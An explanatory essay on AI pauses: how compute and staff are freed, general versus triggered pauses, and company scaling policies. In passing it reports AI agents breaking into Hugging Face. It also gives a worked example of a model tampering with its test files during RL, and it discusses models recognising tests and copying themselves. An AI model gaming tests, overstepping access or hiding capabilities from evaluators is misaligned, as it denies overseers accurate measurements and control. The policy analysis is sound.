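# What a pause in frontier AI development would buy

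## What can be paused and what that frees

A pause in frontier AI development is a temporary halt to some of the work companies do to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Researchers and campaigners have called for one since at least 2023, mostly so that safety work can catch up with what the models can do. A recurring question about these calls, as Dario Amodei (2026) puts it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is "what would you do with the extra time?" Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, thinks that nobody had a good answer in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but that there is one now.

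The value of extra time depends on how people and machines use it. Halting one kind of work frees only some of them, and which ones depends on what stops.

### Three uses of the same chips

Frontier developers need compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. Li Gan's economics paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides the uses of compute into three: capabilities research, safety research and inference. Capabilities research includes training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. Safety research covers alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. Inference means running a finished model, in this case for customers. While a chip is being used to answer customers' questions, it can't be used to train or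 test a successor.

Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock-market listing, which Tom's Hardware covered in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27 percent of that served paying customers, and at least about 66 percent went to training, research and the staff's own use of Claude. Tom's Hardware also reports that the company treats compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and that its customers want more than it can supply.

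Safety research gets a small part of the larger share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a breakdown for one week in July. Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development that week, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Multiplying the two shares puts safety research at roughly 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute, but this is a loose estimate because one share covers half a year of spending and the other a single week.

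Not every chip can be switched to another use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may lack the control to move those chips to research. Hardware can also limit what chips are used for. According to Tom's Hardware, in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design*, SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer mixes types of chip in a way that reportedly made it a poor fit for training, so Anthropic rents it for inference.

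People are even harder to move, but it does happen. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company shifted roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in spring 2026, and rotated some researchers from model training into safeguards. The engineers had been working on new product features, so moving them did not require a halt to training.

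### What stops at each stage

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data on a large block of chips. Halting it frees those chips and the engineers who keep the run going. Many of their colleagues can carry on as before, preparing data for the next big run and, unless the halt also covers them, running small experiments. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that even under a pause that bans all training, companies could stockpile data for later and their staff would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

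Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model tries tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Staff build the tasks and graders, so pausing RL frees their time as well as chips. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its RL tasks for about a month and asked the staff who owned them to test and repair them. It flagged more than a tenth of the tasks as faulty. A pause in RL can also be narrow. OpenAI's two-week pause that summer covered its latest models intended for release, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

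Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release. Stopping it frees the chips that ran the model for staff, but not the staff themselves, who, including safety researchers, have to work without a tool that many of them now rely on. OpenAI faced this problem after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Safety and alignment experiments then had to move to more secure systems along with everything else, and OpenAI gave them priority.

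A rule can also single out one internal use, the research that produces the next model, and leave staff free to use the newest model for everything else. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Few chips come free, since the older model needs chips too, and nobody changes jobs. The research just goes more slowly, with a weaker assistant. (An odd side effect is that the public might get to use a model before the company's own researchers could use it for their work.)

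How much a pause would slow progress depends on AI research automation, the use of models to do the research that produces the next models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged and could match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, though people still chose most of the research directions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports second-hand that by the autumn Claude "led" 26 percent of AI development tasks at the company. Finished models would therefore keep writing code and running experiments after a training run stopped, unless the pause also covered them.

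Holding back a public release frees the least. The launch staff have less to do, and the chips that would have served the new model keep serving the old one, but training, internal deployment and research on the successor all continue. News coverage tends to conflate a delayed release with a halt in development, because a halt can also delay a release. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a model with worrying hacking ability, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that any launch could slip as a result.

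### How a pause starts, how far it reaches and how it ends

A general pause halts some stage of frontier development without waiting for a specific danger sign in a specific model. Holden Karnofsky's *We're not ready* (2023) gives a typical reason for one, which does not depend on what any one model has done. He saw a better than 10 percent chance that AI powerful enough to transform society would arrive within a few years, and no realistic prospect of adequate protection by then. If it were up to him, he wrote, "the world would pause now".

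A triggered pause begins when somebody observes something specific, such as a model that can break into well-defended computer systems or one that deceives its testers. Anthropic made a commitment of this kind, promising to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. According to Axios, it rolled back that promise in February 2026.

The start, reach and end of a pause can vary separately, although the two names suggest complete packages and much of the argument between their supporters treats them that way. A government could order every developer to stop large RL runs on 1 March, whether or not there had been a sign of danger, until outside auditors had approved their monitoring. That would be a general pause with a narrow reach. Or a company could stop all research for thirty days after a model escaped from a test, then restart on day thirty-one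 whatever it had learnt. That would be a triggered pause with a broad reach and a fixed length.

Anthropic holds that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". This list omits the pause's scope, which determines how many people and chips it would free.

A pause can end on a set date or when an exit condition is met, meaning that somebody has shown or done what is required before the paused work may resume. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports former OpenAI board member Helen Toner's comments on the company's slowdown. She argued that the point was for developers to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, rather than to observe a fixed delay.

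An exit condition probably does more than a trigger to move people onto safety work. If a pause ends on a fixed date, a developer can wait it out while its capabilities researchers plan the next run. If the run can't start until certain safety work is finished, the quickest way back to training is to put people on that work. Anthropic's spring reassignment did this on a small scale. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its old job, and most had met them by early summer. Triggered pauses may therefore concentrate effort partly because they tend to come with exit conditions, and a general pause could have one too.

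Pacing means slowing the advance of capabilities without halting development. Amodei uses the word this way, saying outright that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. The AI Futures Project uses it more broadly, for any control over when models of a given capability arrive, and its first option for pacing is a temporary pause. Amodei's narrower sense is more useful here because pacing and pausing free such different amounts of compute. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company that paces still spends 20 percent of its compute on capabilities research, down from 66 percent, and uses 51 percent to serve customers.

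### Where the freed half goes

Suppose a hypothetical lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. This split comes from Gan's model and is close to the Anthropic figures. If the lab halts capabilities research completely, half of its chips are freed, and they can go to three places.

| Percent of compute | Capabilities | Safety | Customers | Idle |
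|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | 50 | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| Freed half goes to safety | 0 | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Freed half goes to customers | 0 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Freed half stands idle | 0 | 5 | 45 | 50 |

In the second row, safety research has eleven times as many chips as before. Some safety work, such as monitoring, could use many of them. OpenAI estimates that its new system, which checks models' activity for dangerous behaviour, uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. If the same rate applied to everything the invented lab runs for customers, monitoring would take 9 percent of all its compute, nearly twice the old share for safety research. Other safety work would gain less, because the lab would have nothing like eleven times as many safety researchers, and its capabilities researchers would need time to become useful at a different job. Gan notes that nobody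 has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

A pausing lab could earn revenue by using the freed chips to serve customers. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, with demand still unmet, so a lab in its position could probably sell much of the freed capacity. The revenue would make a pause easier to afford, but it would add to safety research only if the lab spent it there. The customer could also be another AI developer. SpaceX, which trains its own Grok models, rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to a company filing that Simon Willison (2026) quotes. If a pausing lab rented its chips to a rival that had not paused, the rival might use them for capabilities research.

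If chips sit idle during a pause, the only benefit is the halt itself. Gan distinguishes the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of continuing to use the present ones. A pause removes only the first, and only while it lasts. The lab also keeps paying for the chips. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon, together worth at least $224 billion over the coming decade, require it to make minimum payments whether or not it uses them.

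Most research at frontier AI companies mixes safety with capabilities, and the AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great trouble telling them apart. Its simplest pause therefore lets companies use compute only to serve outside customers and requires them to leave the rest idle. Applied strictly to the invented lab, that rule would cut safety research from 5 percent of compute to zero, even though the pause is meant to give that research time. The group would like to reserve a minimum amount of compute for safety research if someone can find a way to enforce it.

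The lab could also have doubled the share of its compute spent on safety, from 5 percent to 10 percent, without pausing anything. It would need a tenth of the chips now used for capabilities research, or a ninth of those serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two options. Taking chips from serving customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking them from capabilities research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each stronger model arrives but also makes customers wait longer for better models.

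## The case for a general pause

Supporters of a general pause want models to stop getting stronger for a time. They doubt that reallocating chips while development continues would be enough. The best-known call for such a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people have signed.

### The 2023 letter

The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Work on models up to GPT-4's level could continue. They wanted to step back from a race towards ever larger and less predictable models, and said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general.

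The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed that labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking compliance, so that any system that followed them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would work on making existing models more accurate, interpretable and robust. Developers would also help policymakers set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and decide who is liable when AI causes harm. The signatories also objected, on democratic grounds, to letting "unelected tech leaders" decide whether to build machines that might replace people.

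That is a lot to do in six months, and the letter did not make the end of the pause depend on finishing it. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), an account of a debate among people worried about AI, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the letter's version of a pause. Many participants had signed the letter as a compromise between the positions they really held. He says most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If so, the pause would have stopped very little and freed very few chips or people for the work on the letter's list.

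### The pause Karnofsky would choose

Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a much broader halt later that year. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and with roughly the methods they were using.

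If everyone shared his views, he wrote, governments would back a worldwide pause on investment and work in three areas:

- making general-purpose AI more capable than the best models of the day, including by scaling up language models
- building more of the hardware that is most useful for large training runs
- finding new algorithms that could contribute significantly to stronger models

Researchers could still improve AI at particular tasks, such as resisting users' attempts to trick it into harmful answers. Karnofsky included hardware and algorithms because he feared that if companies kept improving both while only large training runs were banned, progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended, and the international race more intense.

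The pause would end once it was clear how to advance some distance further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and it would resume before anyone went beyond that distance. He thought the world might reasonably spend decades either paused or alternating between small advances and pauses. Meeting his condition for ending a pause would take a lot of safety research, because scientists would have to understand AI well enough to be sure of catching early warning signs. He thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models they had, and that nobody could rule out catastrophe from a model only modestly stronger.

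Karnofsky was much less sure about the pauses that a real government might adopt. He guessed that a US law against training runs beyond the existing frontier would probably do good if people understood that it would last until there was a convincing way to bound the risks. He thought this held even if enforcement was weak at first and no other country took part. Such a law would send other countries a strong signal about how serious the threat was. He expected a badly enforced executive order, which the next president would probably overturn, to do harm. He said he had little confidence in either guess.

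### Pausing now in order to negotiate

The signal a pause would send to other countries has become central to the AI Futures Project's position. On 1 December 2026, the group's Eli Lifland published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply to an essay by Amodei, who thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026) argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, "to buy time and signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, he thinks the US should resume development, as slowly as it can without losing.

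Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) puts that lead at about six to seven months. A pause by the US alone can't provide the years needed, so its main purpose is to get an agreement that can. Where a paused company's engineers and chips go therefore matters less than it did for the 2023 letter, because even if they sat idle for months, the pause would have succeeded if it led to a treaty.

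There is little evidence about how China would take the signal. When Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, China's Global Times newspaper described his proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, as Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But the newspaper was reacting to an essay by a company's chief executive, who insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A halt that the US government imposed on its own companies might be more convincing, because the US would be giving something up. It would also need a willing president, and Donald Trump responded to Amodei by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

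An American pause would also give the talks a deadline. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American developers' models and proven methods. During a pause, they could presumably keep learning from these until they caught up with the last American models, and would slow down only then. So the US might have little more than half a year to negotiate a treaty before its lead was gone.

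### Plan S

Lifland gives two examples of a deal worth negotiating. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's own proposal. Semafor describes it as a temporary, joint US-China pause in frontier research, during which the industry would build some of the supports for safe development. Plan S is the group's name for a stricter agreement, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades.

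The US and China would lead a coalition that limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. It would ban new runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would apply well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

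The proposal would also restrict research into better algorithms, as Karnofsky would. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 10^24 in a little over two years, which would put it below the limit. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough to train a dangerous model. The paper describes restricting research as normally a bad idea, and the ban is meant to be narrow, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing them and protecting whistleblowers.

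Scher and colleagues leave open the conditions for ending a pause, but they suggest a strong alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues accept that even five years could reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. They want to prepare for a longer halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders who prepare for a long halt could still end it early.

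### What the time is for

The oldest argument for a general pause is that it would give researchers more time to study models that already exist. The 2023 letter and Karnofsky's essay both rely on this argument, and Alexander found some support for it among a handful of alignment researchers, who told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. That sample is small and three years old. But the argument applies especially to researchers outside the companies, who often can't study a model until its release and may have only months before a stronger one replaces it. A general pause would help them even if nobody inside a company changed jobs, because the newest model would stay the newest for longer.

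A pause would also give the public time to deliberate. The 2023 signatories wanted society to have a chance to adapt. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which about 134,000 people have signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely. The one-sentence statement doesn't assign anyone to meet these conditions for lifting the prohibition. Plan S would put people to work directly, although many of them would be inspectors, intelligence analysts and diplomats rather than safety researchers.

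Some supporters think a pause is worth having even if nothing is done with it. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, told Alexander that she and others like her mostly want a long one, in which alignment research might succeed or governments might set up effective regulation. She added that alignment may turn out to be impossible, in which case the pause is simply time "during which we don't die". Anyone who takes that possibility seriously will value a year without superintelligence even if no researchers change jobs.

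A similar view led to a dispute in November 2026. Alexander, who supports working for a global pause, criticised a position he labelled SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He says its supporters believe that companies which take the danger seriously must stop even if their rivals carry on, and that their employees, including those who work on alignment, should quit. He objects that if no global pause follows, the world will have lost some of its most careful developers. The demand that alignment staff resign is also hard to reconcile with using a pause for safety research, because in the short run it would take people away from that research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), replies that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone should need a very good reason to continue. He also thinks resignations obviously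 work to raise the alarm. *The problem with slowing down AI* (AP, 2026) provides recent evidence for this, reporting that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business called for a slowdown in September after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire public warning.

### Why supporters would not wait for a sign

Most people who worry about advanced AI could agree to stop if something alarming happened. Supporters of a general pause think such an agreement is less useful than it seems, first because the alarming event may come too late. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. Once a developer has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running, a ban on further training is no longer enough, and governments also have to control how people use the model. The same is true of a model that can do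 much of the work of AI research, since it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. Delay also allows chips to spread and governments to build secret facilities, which makes any later agreement harder to verify.

People may also explain a warning sign away. A company that has promised to stop under certain conditions has a strong incentive to argue that those conditions haven't quite been met, or that a quick fix has dealt with them. Regulators might conclude that only one company's model was unsafe and leave the others alone. These pressures grow as AI makes more money, so a company that would find it painful to stop today may find it nearly impossible once its models can replace most of its customers' staff.

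The remaining problem is that agreements take years. Governments have to want a pause, then work out how to verify it, then negotiate, probably more than once. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. In an emergency, a president could probably halt American companies much faster, but a halt that also binds China can't begin the day somebody sees a danger sign unless governments have already done most of this work.

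The events of 2026 partly support this argument. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was about as public a warning as one could expect. Amodei cited the break-in when he called for a slowdown, and his main rivals backed him. But Trump refused, and at the start of December the AI Futures Project was still trying to persuade the US to pause and open negotiations. The warning changed minds, perhaps more than years of argument had, but nearly five months later it had not produced an agreement.

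People who would rather wait reply that an early pause uses up political will while the danger is still hard to see. If governments stop AI development at great expense and nothing terrible happens, the public may decide that the warnings were exaggerated and refuse to support a second pause when it matters more. Karnofsky himself worried that a poorly designed pause could leave people feeling that supporters had "cried wolf". There may also be too little political will for an early pause in the first place. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about Plan S, Aaron Scher compares AI with CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned. He guesses that the AI industry is roughly thirty times larger, and he notes that people do not yet universally see AI as dangerous in the way they see nuclear or chemical weapons.

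Supporters of an early pause argue that it could build political will for a later one rather than use it up. Many people oppose a pause because they think it is impossible, and a successful one would prove them wrong. It would also leave behind inspectors, laws and working relationships that a later pause could use. The covid pandemic is an imperfect comparison, but it suggests there is some truth in both views. Governments learnt how to develop and distribute vaccines very quickly, while lockdowns lost much of their public support after the first one. A pause in AI development would disrupt far fewer lives than a lockdown, so the backlash might be milder. Nobody has tried one on this scale, so any prediction about whether a first pause would make a second more likely is close to a guess.

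Some of the slow work can be done without settling this. Scher and colleagues propose to build up to Plan S in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that require much less of governments than a halt does. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies took a similar approach in a letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. If governments had those tools, the years of preparation would come before the danger sign, so waiting for one would be less risky.

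## The case for a pause triggered by an observation

Supporters of a triggered pause would wait for a sign because they think people use a halt better when they know what it is for. If a company stops training after its testers find a particular fault, its staff know what to fix, its managers can justify taking people off other work, and everyone can tell what would end the halt. Without such a finding, the company has to choose among many worthwhile safety projects, and its capabilities researchers may see little reason to join any of them.

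### One fault, from discovery to restart

Suppose a company is training a model by RL on programming tasks, with a grader that rewards code that passes a set of tests. The company has decided in advance to stop the run if the model tampers with those tests in more than 1 percent of attempts. Six weeks in, staff find that it does so in 4 percent, and they stop the run.

The engineers who build the tasks compare the attempts in which the model cheated. Most come from a few hundred tasks where someone left the test files editable, so training has been rewarding the model for changing them. The engineers lock the files. Because the model has already learnt to edit them, they also go back to a copy of the model they saved before the cheating began. Alignment researchers check whether that copy cheats in other ways.

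Before restarting, the company wants good evidence that the rate is now below 1 percent. A model that still cheated in 1 percent of attempts would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 attempts without cheating, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. So if the model completes 300 new tasks without cheating, the company can rule out a rate of 1 percent or more at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the model cheats once, the company needs about 475 attempts in total, with no further cheating, to reach the same confidence level. Someone outside the training team checks the results, and then the run resumes.

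At each point somebody has a definite job, but only part of the company can work on the fault. People who prepare pretraining data can't do much to help, and a few hundred test attempts need a tiny share of the chips the run was using. Some idle researchers might leave for a rival that is still training. The company could assign everyone a safety project in advance, but it wouldn't know which skills it needed until it had found the fault.

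There is some evidence that a defined problem concentrates effort even when nobody stops training. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes how Anthropic, where Karnofsky has worked full-time since January 2025, made its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Company policy required this protection for its more capable models. Researchers built filters to screen requests and answers, and engineers added them to the systems that serve customers. Other staff handled complaints about false alarms and made sure that cloud partners ran the same filters. These people had different bosses and priorities, and Karnofsky believes they would have achieved less without something like the written requirement. He is unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort it got. His account suggests that a specific requirement can get people across a company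 to work on the same problem, but it doesn't show that they also need a pause to do so.

A company can also move people to safety work without having found a fault. In November 2026, Anthropic put off the early training of its next model until January and said that no particular safety problem had prompted this. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment projects. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, that only an observed problem frees effort for safety. The decision was not unprompted, though, because it followed months of alarming incidents at several companies, including Anthropic.

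### Two designs from 2023

Karnofsky had earlier helped develop the general idea behind triggered pauses, which he calls an if-then commitment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and will delay development or release if they aren't ready.

In the 2023 debate that Alexander wrote about, one contributor proposed requiring this kind of pause by law. Developers would run fairly standard tests, for example of whether a model could copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. They would have to pause once the model could do 80 percent of the necessary subtasks with 80 percent reliability. They could resume after showing that the risks would not arise.

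This threshold has a safety margin. Suppose replication takes ten consecutive steps, and a model succeeds at each of eight steps 80 percent of the time and at each of the other two 30 percent of the time. The model meets the threshold but would complete all ten steps in only about 1.5 percent of attempts (0.8^8 × 0.3^2). The margin is much smaller if the model can retry a step after failing, as a model loose on the internet often could.

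The contributor had political reasons for preferring a conditional pause. Most people can agree not to build something very dangerous, and a rule about future models doesn't require anyone to give up what they are already doing. The contributor also guessed that a later pause would last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to continue it, and that researchers would benefit from studying stronger models. An unconditional pause would be easier to explain and harder to game, but the contributor thought these advantages were fairly small.

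Neither a test nor a threshold settles what rival companies should do. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, took up this problem in 2023 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
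3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The first developer locks the model down, finds out why it failed, and adds protections.
5. Developers resume once they have met a safety threshold.

The halt would cover much more than one training run. Developers would stop training and fine-tuning the failed model and any similar ones, and delay runs they had scheduled. They would not release these models, and would restrict access to similar models that customers already used. They would also stop publishing related research, so that nobody outside the scheme could use it to build the same capability. Alaga and Schuett think developers should arguably stop doing that research too. If it continued, capabilities researchers could spend the pause preparing for the next run.

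During the halt, the developer would train the model further to try to make it safer, and would restrict who could use it and how. Alaga and Schuett expected safety research to be especially valuable then because researchers would be studying a real danger in a real model. They thought interpretability still took too long to be practical in a pause, so the developer would have to rely on testing the model's behaviour for much of the diagnosis.

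Only one company in this scheme has a fault to repair. Alaga and Schuett think its rivals are unlikely to help investigate it, because of competition law and the need to protect trade secrets. The rivals should check and improve their own models where appropriate, but they might find nothing wrong. For them, the halt would be much like a general pause, and their managers would have the same trouble deciding what staff should do. As a triggered pause covers more companies, the observation gives a clear task to a smaller share of the paused staff.

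Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor whose findings bind them all, or a law. They favour the shared auditor for the near term and a law eventually. They also cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

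### What companies promised

In the first version of its scaling policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training or delay release if its models' capabilities outran its protections. The policy grouped these protections into numbered AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. During a pause, staff would work on the security and other measures still required to continue safely, and business partners would keep access to existing models.

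That list was incomplete. Anthropic had defined the second and third levels and promised to define the fourth by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had still not publicly defined the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had set that level's capability thresholds, but Obsolete pointed out that it had originally promised detailed warning-sign tests as well. Without those tests or a settled list of protections, staff would have had trouble preparing for a fourth-level pause or knowing when they could end one.

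The restart conditions for the third level were clearer. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model that had passed a threshold once it had put the required protections in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones.

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, which it applied to its models in August 2026. The framework uses two main capability levels, High and Critical. Against misuse, OpenAI aims for safeguards that resist users' tricks, detect harmful activity and restrict some access to vetted people. The company says it will "halt further development" if a model reaches a Critical threshold. One threshold for self-improving AI is met if models improve as much as they did between o1 and o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. This is a fairly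 concrete sign for staff to look for, but OpenAI does not say in the framework whether it would withdraw models already in use.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company had a clear policy of stopping development until it could put adequate protections in place. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest on it, at 50 percent, and the other eight mostly scored 25 percent or less. Even the top scorers left themselves a lot of discretion. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", and Meta promised to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could continue if a rival's model were equally dangerous. The grades involve judgement and measure only what companies wrote down, which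 may differ from what they would do.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment behind its grade. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, the first of which was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies could finish.

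The company also said that governments had come to prioritise competitiveness and growth over AI safety, and that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the protections it had planned. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as "currently not possible". Competition was another reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

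Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, still contains two commitments to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. Under the first, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may end this delay if it loses its lead. Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

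These conditions depend partly on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and it admits it will often know too little to tell whether they apply. The first condition seems unlikely to apply soon, because several companies are close together at the frontier. Outside these cases, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic (2026) added in an April note on the policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Amodei went a little further in November. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he wrote that if the company ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He did not name an observation that would convince it of this, so neither staff nor outsiders can tell how close it is to stopping.

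### Too high, gamed or rewritten

How late a trigger goes off depends on its threshold. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold, because a pause is so disruptive, but they also want to catch every truly dangerous model. They leave open how to balance the two. The contributor to the 2023 debate preferred to err on the side of caution, for instance by pausing once a model passed ten of the replication tests then in use. A lower threshold leaves more time to act but causes more false alarms.

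Even honest testers have to make judgement calls near the threshold. A model whose true reliability on a subtask is exactly 80 percent will succeed in seven or fewer of ten attempts about a third of the time. A company that wanted to avoid a pause could accept the lower score, or stop looking for better ways to bring out the model's abilities. It could also train the model on material that resembled the tests of its safeguards, so that the model passed them while remaining dangerous elsewhere. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some tests secret and using long evaluations in which people vary the questions as they go. These measures help less if a model can recognise that someone is testing it, which Anthropic expects to become more common.

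A trigger can distort a company's judgement even if the company doesn't cheat. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could have meant very expensive protections or a pause. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, says the requirements were harming the company's assessment of risk. Under the old rules, he writes, staff would constantly have had to argue either that their models were below the thresholds or that their protections were good enough. In 2023 the supporter of conditional pauses did not expect the leading companies to game a rule soon, because they cared at least somewhat about safety. Karnofsky's account suggests that the pressure is strong even at a company that cares a good deal.

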